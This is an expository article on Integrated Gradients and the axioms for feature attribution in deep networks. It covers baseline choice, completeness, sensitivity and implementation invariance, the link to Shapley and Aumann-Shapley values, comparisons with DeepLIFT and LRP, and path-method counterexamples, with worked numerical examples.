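# Axiomatic attribution for deep networks and the problem of choosing a baseline

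## Dividing a prediction among its inputs: the 2017 proposal

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input (a pixel, a word, an atom in a molecule) a number for how much it contributed to the output. These methods are mainly used with deep neural networks, because nobody can tell why a network made a prediction by looking at its millions of internal parameters. By 2017 researchers had proposed many such methods, which could give different answers about the same prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), three researchers at Google, proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to judge attribution methods by axioms, or properties that any acceptable method should have. They also introduced their own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), which divides a prediction among the input features relative to a comparison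 input, called the baseline, that the user has to supply.

### Networks, gradients and saturation

For attribution, a trained network is a function F that takes n numbers and returns one number. The image classifier in the 2017 paper takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour intensities each, so n is 150,528. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of 1,000 possible labels. To explain why the network labelled a photograph "fireboat", one takes F to be the score for that label.

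The gradient of F at an input is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂F/∂xᵢ, one for each feature. Each is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Deep learning libraries compute gradients efficiently because training depends on them. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, and people routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction. Doing the same with the gradient of a deep network is therefore a reasonable first attempt at attribution.

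However, networks saturate, which means that the score flattens out as the evidence for a label builds up. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a forerunner to the axiomatic paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that the network labels "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of the image in those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so its high score did not depend on them. The researchers then gradually dimmed thirty random images to black and recorded the scores. The score flattened out for every image, and for most of them it had done so by a fifth of full brightness. Gradients near the original photograph therefore describe small residual adjustments, while the changes that lifted the score from about zero happened when the image was still dim.

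### The attribution problem

For a function F and an input x, Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution of the prediction at x relative to a baseline input x′ as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). This definition leaves "contribution" undefined, so any list of n numbers would qualify without further conditions, which the axioms supply.

The definition includes a baseline input, x′, and a prediction has an attribution only relative to that baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies this on the counterfactual grounds that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A network cannot run with a feature missing, since it needs a number in every slot, so the paper uses a single baseline input to model absence. It argues that most networks have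 a natural baseline where the prediction is neutral, such as an all-black image for object recognition. The definition does not settle whether a black image really represents absence.

### The formula

IG starts from the baseline and moves to the input in a straight line, collecting gradients on the way. For feature i,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α marks the position on the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). Between these ends, the point x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two. With a black baseline, the blends are dimmed copies of the photograph. The integral averages the gradient for feature i over the whole path. This average includes the early part of the path, where the score is still rising, so saturation at the end no longer hides the feature's effect.

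The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the change in the feature from the baseline to the input. A gradient has units of score per unit of feature, so multiplying by this change gives an amount of score. The factor is zero when a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, so that feature gets zero attribution, however steeply the function changes with it.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property is completeness, and the proof takes three lines. Write g(α) for the score at position α, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

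g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG attributions on the right.

Completeness holds for any reasonably smooth path, not only the straight line. By the fundamental theorem for line integrals, adding up the gradient along such a path gives the difference between the network's outputs at the two endpoints. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, use this theorem to derive completeness for all path methods, which add up gradients along some path from baseline to input. They require the partial derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the path. Common networks have kinks where the derivative jumps, but completeness still holds if the path only crosses a few of them.

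If the baseline's score is near zero, as it is for the black image, the attributions add up to almost all of F(x). Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that one can then ignore the baseline and read the attributions as shares of the prediction itself. Completeness also has uses beyond attribution to inputs. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) start from the same equation and expand the chain rule through every layer. This splits the output difference among individual routes through the network's units, and the contributions of all the routes from one pixel add up to that pixel's IG attribution.

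### An example by hand

For F = x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the score is 0 at the baseline and 6 at the input. The points on the line between them are (2α, 3α).

The partial derivative of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the line and averages 3/2. The first feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 3/2 = 3. The partial derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α and averages 1. The second feature changes by 3, so its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions sum to 6, as completeness requires. The simpler method of multiplying each value by its partial derivative at the input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first feature and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second, a total of 12, which is twice the score being divided.

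If the baseline moves to (1, 1) while the function and the input stay the same, the score at the baseline is 1, which leaves 5 to divide. The points on the line are (1 + α, 1 + 2α), the average derivatives are 2 and 3/2, and the distances are 1 and 2, so the attributions are 2 and 3. Changing only the baseline has made the second feature's attribution larger than the first's, when the two were equal before. Both sets of attributions satisfy completeness.

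The example also shows a limit that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge, which is that attributions give one number per feature and so cannot represent interactions between features. A different function, F = 1.5x₁ + x₂, has the same attributions of 3 and 3 for the same input and the baseline (0, 0). Each feature contributes independently in that function, whereas in the product neither has any effect while the other is zero.

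### Computing it

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so in practice one approximates it with a sum. One picks a number of steps m, computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the right value. They advised developers to compare the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) every time and raise m if the two disagree.

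In the product example with baseline (0, 0), their sum gives 3(m + 1)/m for each feature. Ten steps give 3.3 for each feature, a total of 6.6, which is 10 percent too high. Twenty steps reduce the error to 5 percent, and 300 steps reduce it to a third of a percent. The tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, instead uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring gradients. In this example, that rule would give exactly 3 for each feature at any m, because the gradient rises in a straight line.

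The number of steps a network needs varies widely. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, reports that four steps recover 99.42 percent of a shift in predicted temperature. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation network. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) covers four language models of seven to eight billion parameters. Three of them settled at around 500 steps, and the researchers used 1,000 for the fourth, Qwen.

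The number of steps needed varies between inputs as well as between models. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, used the language model BERT on 100 news texts and looked for the smallest number of steps that brought the error for each text within 5 percent. More than 60 of the texts needed no more than 100 steps, and 98 needed no more than 1,000. But a few still had large errors, at least one of them above 700 percent at 5,000 steps. The researchers attribute this to the gradient being near zero along most of the line and changing sharply in a few narrow places, which evenly spaced points may hit or miss. They recommend raising the number of steps for each input separately until the error is small, instead of using one setting for a whole dataset.

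*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the attributions and F(x) − F(x′) is exactly the numerical error of the summed integral. (The paper also presents a network built from polynomials, for which a small fixed number of points eliminates that error; eight are enough for a network of four blocks.) A large gap therefore always means that the sum approximates the integral poorly. A small gap is weaker evidence that the attributions are accurate, because an overestimate for one feature can cancel an underestimate for another. The check doesn't help in choosing a baseline, since sensible and absurd baselines both pass with enough steps.

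### The Shapley value

IG is related to the Shapley value, an older rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members, and later work on attribution often compares the two. If the members join one at a time, a member's share is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when that member joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 and showed that it is the only one to satisfy certain simple postulates of symmetry, efficiency and additivity. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the group's total earnings, and it corresponds to completeness in IG.

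Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates it with gloves. A pair of gloves is worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. One person owns a left glove, and two people own a right glove each. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless they arrive first, which happens in a third of the possible orders of arrival, so their share is 2/3 of a dollar. An owner of a right glove completes a pair only by arriving second, just after the owner of the left glove, which happens in one of the six orders, so each gets 1/6 of a dollar.

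When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the players. Each feature starts at its baseline value and switches to its input value when it joins. For F = x₁ × x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), whichever feature joins first adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each gets 3. IG gives the same result here, but the two rules differ in general. For F = x₁² × x₂ with the same baseline and input (1, 1), IG gives 2/3 to the first feature and 1/3 to the second, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

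The 1967 paper also contains a formula for games with a continuum of individually insignificant players, such as the many small owners of land and labour in an economy. It integrates partial derivatives along the straight line from nothing to the full totals, and has the same form as IG with a baseline of zero. Intuitively, the path is straight because when a great many tiny players arrive in random order, the group at any moment is a scaled-down copy of the whole. Robert Aumann and Shapley developed this theory in a 1974 book, and economists call the resulting way of sharing costs the Aumann–Shapley method. Sundararajan and colleagues note that IG corresponds to this method.

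In the glove game it is obvious what the group earns without a given player, but in a network someone has to choose what value a feature takes when it is "not there". The Shapley value depends on that choice as much as IG does.

### What the authors did with it, and why they wanted axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to five networks: the image classifier, a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, one that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, a translation system, and a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. The baseline was a black image for the two image networks. For the other three, they made the baseline by setting the numbers that encode words or atoms to zero, except that in translation they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

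Most of the results are pictures of attributions that look right. The retina attributions fall on lesions, and in the translation the German "morgen" gets its score mostly from "morning". This is encouraging, but an attribution can match a person's expectations without reflecting what the network computes.

The chemistry case is better evidence because the attributions exposed a fault in the network. In one version of the network, several atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. In the 2016 paper's example, five carbon atoms all scored 0.0043, even though one was bonded to an oxygen and another was not. The paper traces this to the architecture. With only one convolution layer, the network never fully combined the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind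 of bond contributed identically. The network still predicted well, so accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem. The finding depends on the attributions being equal and hardly at all on their size. Atoms that play interchangeable roles in the function would have received equal attributions under any baseline that gave them equal values.

In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues compared IG with the plain gradient in two tests. In the first, they removed the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels from each of 150 images and found that the score fell further with IG's ranking than with the gradient's. In the second, they took 100 images on which people had drawn boxes around the object. IG placed a larger share of the attribution inside the box than the gradient did in 82 of them, with an average difference of 8.4 percent. They had reservations about both results. An image with thousands of pixels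 blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A network may also legitimately use an object's surroundings; for a picture of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted the leaf. They concluded that it was "hard to come up with a perfect evaluation technique" and relied instead on looking at a large number of examples, which they admitted was open to cherry-picking.

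By 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues were arguing for axioms because attributions are hard to test empirically. When an attribution looks wrong, the cause may be the unnatural data that the test creates, a network that relies on odd features, or a bad attribution method, and they found no empirical test that could separate these. Whether a method satisfies an axiom can be proved without looking at any data. They say this rules out only artefacts of the method, not those of the data or the network. They began with two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance, and found that most earlier methods break one or the other. They then argued that a longer list of axioms leads to IG.

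## Sensitivity and implementation invariance

The sensitivity axiom concerns a simple case. If an input and its baseline differ in exactly one feature, and the network's outputs for the two differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Nothing else can have caused the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this Sensitivity(a), and they test the gradient against it with a function of one variable:

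f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function in neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The function f therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x.

The output of f rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, so sensitivity requires a nonzero attribution for x. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. Integrated gradients (IG) instead averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

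This one-variable example shows the same saturation as the "reflex camera" photograph. Methods that remove one feature at a time and measure the change in output also fail under saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a two-input network that computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The output is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1. At (1, 1), both partial derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other input alone is enough. IG with baseline (0, 0) gives each input 1/2.

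Methods that fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour near the input, such as LIME, can fail in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the neighbourhood these methods sample may not extend beyond the flat region.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are methods from computer vision that change how a signal travels back through a network. To compute an ordinary gradient, one starts at the output and works back layer by layer, multiplying by local derivatives. At a ReLU, the signal gets through only if the unit's input was positive when the network made its prediction. Deconvolution ignores that condition and instead blocks negative signals. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions.

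In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU has a minus sign in front of it, so the backpropagated signal that reaches it is −1 and both methods block it. They therefore give x zero at every input. On this function they do worse than the plain gradient, which they modify and which is 1 at x = 0.5, where the function is increasing.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that saturation causes both failures because the two methods pass a signal back only through units that are active at the input. This is true of guided backpropagation but not of deconvolution, which, under the rules that Shrikumar and colleagues set out, passes a signal back based only on its sign. This sign rule can make both methods miss features that lower the score.

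### How little sensitivity requires

Sensitivity presupposes a baseline, and whether the gradient violates it depends on which baseline is chosen. With the baseline at 1.5 instead of 0, f is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the axiom doesn't require a nonzero attribution, and the gradient and IG both give 0. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to the input, and at x = 2 that effect is indeed 0. Shrikumar and colleagues regard the lack of a reference point as a limitation of gradients, because it leaves out how the output behaves over a range of inputs. Their objection is a reason to compare the input with a reference point, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

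The sensitivity axiom is also weak once a baseline is chosen. It applies only when the input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output differs too, whereas a photograph differs from a black image in almost every pixel. Even when it applies, any non-zero attribution to that feature satisfies it, however small and of either sign. A rule could therefore satisfy sensitivity by giving the feature 1 in these cases and giving every feature zero in all others. That rule would be useless for photographs because it would give every pixel zero.

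Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, for every such pair. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) says that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues add that the implication holds for integrated gradients (IG) and for other path methods with monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction. In those methods, a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution, so if only one feature differs, it gets the whole difference in output.

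Other methods can satisfy completeness and still break sensitivity. A rule that always gives the entire difference in output to the first feature is complete, but it gives the second feature nothing even when only the second changes. A path method can also break sensitivity if its path doubles back. For F = x₁ × x₂ with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), only x₁ changes, and the output goes from 0 to 1. If the path first lowers x₂ to 0, then raises x₁ to 1, then raises x₂ back to 1, the output changes only on the last leg, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0.

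### Two methods that work backwards from the output

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give a feature a non-zero score even where the gradient is zero, so Sundararajan and colleagues object to them on other grounds.

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network once on the input and once on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. It records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. For a ReLU, its Rescale rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input and uses this ratio where ordinary backpropagation would use the derivative. For a weighted sum, the method uses the weights themselves. Multiplying these numbers back through the layers gives each feature's share, and the shares add up to the change in the output.

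LRP passes the output score backward through the network as "relevance". It divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. As *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) explains, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if the network has no biases (constant terms) or the rule omits them. LRP is a family of such rules, and the differences between them matter below.

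### Implementation invariance and the two networks

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Implementation invariance requires such networks to get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which does not depend on how the network is built. They add that a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training could settle on different parameter values for the same function, depending on where it started. They consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for this reason.

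Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because a function's derivative doesn't depend on how the function is implemented, and IG satisfies it because it is computed from gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) lists two other methods that satisfy it: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value.

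To show that DeepLIFT and LRP do not, the 2017 paper uses a pair of small networks, here called A and B:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. When x₁ is below 1, both expressions are zero or negative, so both networks return 0. The networks are therefore equivalent. At the input (3, 1) both return 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both return 0. Sundararajan and colleagues report these attributions for x₁ and x₂:

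| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Integrated gradients (IG) follows the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), whose points are (3α, α). Both networks return 0 until α = 1/2 and 3α − 1 − α after that. The partial derivatives with respect to the two inputs are 0 on the first half of the line and 1 and −1 on the second, so their averages over the whole line are 1/2 and −1/2. Multiplying these by the distances 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

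In network A, DeepLIFT passes changes of 3 and 1 through the inner ReLUs in full. The input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, while the output changes by 1. The ratio of output change to input change is 1/2, so the contributions of 3 and −1 shrink to 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) turns a change of 3 into a change of 2. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1, so the contributions are 2 and −1.

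The two networks differ in where they subtract the 1. Network A subtracts it after combining the features, and DeepLIFT divides the resulting reduction between both of them. Network B subtracts it from x₁ alone, and DeepLIFT assigns the whole reduction to x₁. LRP gives the same numbers when its rule leaves out the constant. It divides the output of 1 in proportion to 3 and −1 in network A, and in proportion to 2 and −1 in network B.

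Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by the chain rule. Multiplying derivatives back through the intermediate steps always gives the derivative of the whole function, whichever steps a network uses. They say that this fails for discrete ratios. However, their formula for showing this has only one intermediate quantity, and the change in that quantity cancels, so the two sides are equal. The failure requires a unit that combines several features. The values at the two ends then determine the total change but not how to divide it among the features. DeepLIFT makes that division unit by unit, so rearranging the units can change the result. Shrikumar and colleagues prove a chain rule for their own ratios, but it guarantees only the total. In the table, the totals are 1.5 − 0.5 and 2 − 1, which both equal 1.

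The 2017 paper's conclusion about LRP does not apply to every version. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that ε-LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. This gives (3, −1) for both A and B, so ε-LRP passes the invariance test. But these attributions add up to 2 when the output is 1, and the method gives 0 for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Because ε-LRP is a gradient method in these networks, it satisfies implementation invariance but violates sensitivity.

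### A larger network, and ordinary rewrites

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, produced the same effect in VGG19, a standard image network. They arranged four images in a grid and gave each its own classifier, with no connection to the other three. Then they inserted a layer with two extra units that both summed activity from the disconnected images. The units had opposite signs and cancelled exactly in the next layer, so the function stayed the same. When they applied LRP with the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance back only through positive contributions, nearly all the relevance moved to images that could not affect the output.

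Rao and colleagues designed this layer to cause problems, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one like it. Two training runs also don't normally end in exactly the same function. But equivalent networks do arise in ordinary engineering. After training, programmers often merge a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales a network's internal values, into a neighbouring layer without changing the network's function.

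Even coding style can affect attributions. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, contains special code to apply DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to operations written as plain function calls, because its usual mechanism detects only those written as modules.

### Agreement on all inputs

Implementation invariance applies only to networks that give equal outputs for every possible input. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states this condition explicitly in its version of the axiom and also requires the same explanation set-up for both models. In practice, people can compare networks only on the data they have.

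The pair A and B shows how much this leaves open. Without the outer ReLU, they become

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)

k(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)

These two functions agree whenever x₁ is at least 1. If x₁ is never below 1 in real data, no test on that data can tell them apart. But with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), IG gives (3, −1) for h and (2, −1) for k. The difference comes entirely from the part of the line where x₁ is below 1, which contains no real inputs. With baseline (1, 0), the functions agree along the whole line, and IG gives (2, −1) for both. So two classifiers that give the same scores to every photograph may get different attributions relative to a black image, and this does not violate the axiom.

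Changing the units of the input is another case that the axiom does not cover. One model might read temperatures in Celsius, while another reads them in kelvin and subtracts 273 before doing the same calculation. The two models make the same predictions about the same weather, but they are different functions of their inputs. With a baseline of 0 for both, IG compares the first model's input with the freezing point of water and the second's with absolute zero. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) lists invariance to such shifts as a separate requirement and names IG among the methods that can fail it. Shifting the baseline along with the data removes the problem, but the user has to know to do this.

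### The case for using the network's structure

Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, argue that examining individual units can reveal what IG misses. Their example is the function min(x₁, x₂), with both references at 0. IG attributes the whole output to the smaller input. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does the same, so they added a second rule, RevealCancel, which tracks positive and negative contributions to each unit separately and attributes half the output to each input.

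They also trained a network on simulated DNA, where one task was to recognise sequences containing two patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. IG sometimes gave TAL1 a score of zero or less when both patterns were present, although the task depends on both. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

This is evidence against IG on such tasks, but it doesn't show that a method needs the network's internals. The Shapley value also divides the minimum equally, and it depends only on the function. Shrikumar and colleagues present RevealCancel as an improved approximation of the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between divisions "somewhat subjective".

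The better argument for DeepLIFT is that it takes less computation. It needs a single backward pass after the prediction, while IG needs tens or hundreds of gradients, and an exact Shapley value is infeasible to compute for an image. According to the documentation of kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the developers' own code, this advantage matters most when using a collection of references. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of IG, though not for recurrent networks that multiply internal signals together.

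The case for LRP relies more openly on the model's structure. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts it as an advantage that propagation methods are "not oblivious to the model which they explain". It says that suitable rules give good explanations with one forward and one backward pass, and that LRP avoids two weaknesses of gradients, which can jump suddenly and, in deep networks, fluctuate almost like noise. *AttnLRP* (2024) makes a similar case for transformers, the architecture behind language models, and adds that researchers can design rules for new kinds of operation.

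Jumps are a much bigger problem for the gradient at a single point than for IG. For a ReLU that switches on at 10, the gradient multiplied by the input jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes that value, whereas IG with baseline 0 gives x − 10, which rises smoothly from zero. Noise is a fairer criticism of IG, since Lundstrom and colleagues report that people generally blame noisy IG attributions on sharp fluctuations in the gradient. ε-LRP cannot avoid either problem in ReLU networks, because there it is itself a gradient method.

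Researchers who work on LRP also use axioms. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) starts from conservation, which LRP applies to every layer or even every unit, and finds that multiplying the gradient by the input violates it in two components of the transformer. Conservation in this strong form is a condition on a network's internals, so it cannot be stated for a function alone. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Here the preference depends on what the user wants explained. A and B should get the same attributions if the user wants to explain the network's behaviour, but there is a reason to treat them differently if the user wants to explain the computation, because they subtract the 1 in different places.

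Later defences of implementation invariance assume that the user wants the network's behaviour explained. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends IG to interactions between features, warns that without the axiom the scores may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. It criticises an earlier method that looks for interactions only in a network's first layer, because two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

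Using a network's structure also doesn't guarantee that a method describes the network's computation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) applied a sanity check that replaces the parameters of a network's later layers with random numbers and tests whether the attributions change. Attributions that explain the computation should change a great deal. LRP failed, as did deconvolution, guided backpropagation and four other methods that alter the backward pass. DeepLIFT was the only method of this kind to pass. This considerably weakens the structural argument for LRP, at least for the versions tested, but not the argument for DeepLIFT.

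Some researchers who use rule-based methods accept implementation invariance and try to repair the violations. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, 2023) gives these violations as one of two reasons why such methods struggle with modern architectures. Canonization repairs them by rewriting a network into an equivalent standard form before the rules are applied, for example by merging its batch-normalisation layers into their neighbours. Merging removes the differences these layers cause, but it would not reconcile the attributions for A and B, which have no such layers.

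## Do the axioms single out one method?

Sensitivity and implementation invariance rule out several popular methods, but Sundararajan and colleagues accept that IG is not the only method to satisfy both. They justify choosing IG by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together, and that, among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry. If both claims were true, the axioms would allow only one way to divide a prediction for a given baseline. Researchers have since found counterexamples to both, and the theorems that replace them need extra axioms, some of which suit economics better than machine learning.

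### Path methods

A path method follows some route γ from the baseline to the input, where γ(t) is the position at time t between 0 and 1. It gives feature i the attribution

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γ′ᵢ(t) dt

Here γ′ᵢ(t) is the rate at which feature i changes at time t. A feature receives credit only while it is changing, and how much it receives depends on the gradient at that point. On the straight line, each feature changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula reduces to IG.

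The attributions can depend heavily on the path from the baseline to the input. For F = x₁ × x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), if x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, then rises to 6. The attributions are therefore 0 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. Changing x₂ first gives 6 and 0, and following the straight line gives 3 and 3.

Every path method satisfies the four axioms in the claim about paths. Implementation invariance and completeness hold for the same reasons as in IG. Dummy holds because a feature that the function ignores has a derivative of zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero. Linearity holds because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. For example, if a model averages the scores of two networks, its attributions are the averages of theirs.

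The claim also includes the converse, that no other method satisfies these axioms. A short argument by Lundstrom and colleagues shows why one might expect this. Suppose two smooth functions have the same partial derivative with respect to feature i at every point. Their difference does not depend on feature i, so dummy gives the feature zero attribution for the difference, and linearity makes its attributions in the two functions equal. For smooth functions, then, the partial derivative with respect to a feature is the only thing in the model that can affect that feature's attribution. Dummy and linearity do not determine which points the derivative is taken at or how those points are weighted.

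### The theorem from cost sharing

The 2017 paper cites a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 for its claim about paths, and gives no proof itself. The theorem is about cost sharing, the branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of a joint project. In a cost-sharing problem, xᵢ is the amount that participant i demands, F(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands, and the attributions are the participants' shares of that cost. The baseline is always zero demand. The Aumann–Shapley rule is one way to set these shares, and it corresponds to IG with a baseline of zero.

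Friedman assumes that costs are zero when nobody demands anything, change smoothly, and never fall when a demand rises. He considers only rules whose shares are never negative, since a demand can only add to the bill. Under these assumptions, the rules that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction along the path. Such an average combines the attributions from several paths, using weights that may depend on the input and the baseline but not on the function.

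Even where Friedman's assumptions hold, the theorem allows averages over monotone paths as well as single paths. The Shapley value is one such average, because each order of switching the features is a monotone path. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the Shapley value satisfies all their axioms if averaging is allowed.

### Paths that double back

A network's score can fall as a feature moves towards its input value, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that Friedman's result carries over because an attribution problem is a cost-sharing problem with the baseline fixed at zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman's result also depends on the assumptions about costs and shares, and that the claim is false without them.

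Their counterexample again uses F = x₁ × x₂, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). On the first leg, x₁ is 0, so the output stays at 0 and neither variable gets any attribution. On the second leg, x₂ is 1, so raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x₁ gets 1. On the last leg, x₁ is 1, so lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and x₂ gets −1. The attributions (1, −1) sum to 0, the difference between the outputs at the two ends.

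This method satisfies implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, but it gives x₂ an attribution of −1 even though x₂ has the same value in the input and the baseline. No monotone path, or average of monotone paths, can produce a negative attribution here, because between 0 and 1 the function never falls when either feature rises. Since x₂ starts and ends at 0 and cannot reverse, the only monotone path in this example runs straight along the x₁ axis and gives attributions of (0, 0).

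The path can also loop more than once. For the same function with input (1, 1), Lundstrom and colleagues calculate that circling the unit square clockwise n times before taking the straight line gives attributions of 0.5 + n and 0.5 − n. With a hundred circuits, two features that play identical roles get 100.5 and −99.5. The four axioms permit all of these results, so on their own they do very little to keep attributions sensible.

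The 2017 paper describes its paths as monotone in the text but leaves that condition out of the formal definition. If paths don't have to be monotone, the looping path in the counterexample also defines a path method. But this changes the claim, and Friedman's theorem does not prove the new version. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that the axioms admit only averages of path methods whose paths have bounded length, whether or not they are monotone, but left the question open. Without that bound, an average over paths that loop more and more times may not have a finite value.

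They add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, to exclude the loops. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. Adding it to completeness, linearity and dummy leaves only averages of monotone path methods. The proof shifts the baseline to zero and adds a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. The other axioms fix the linear function's attributions, so one can subtract them. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along the network's kinks.

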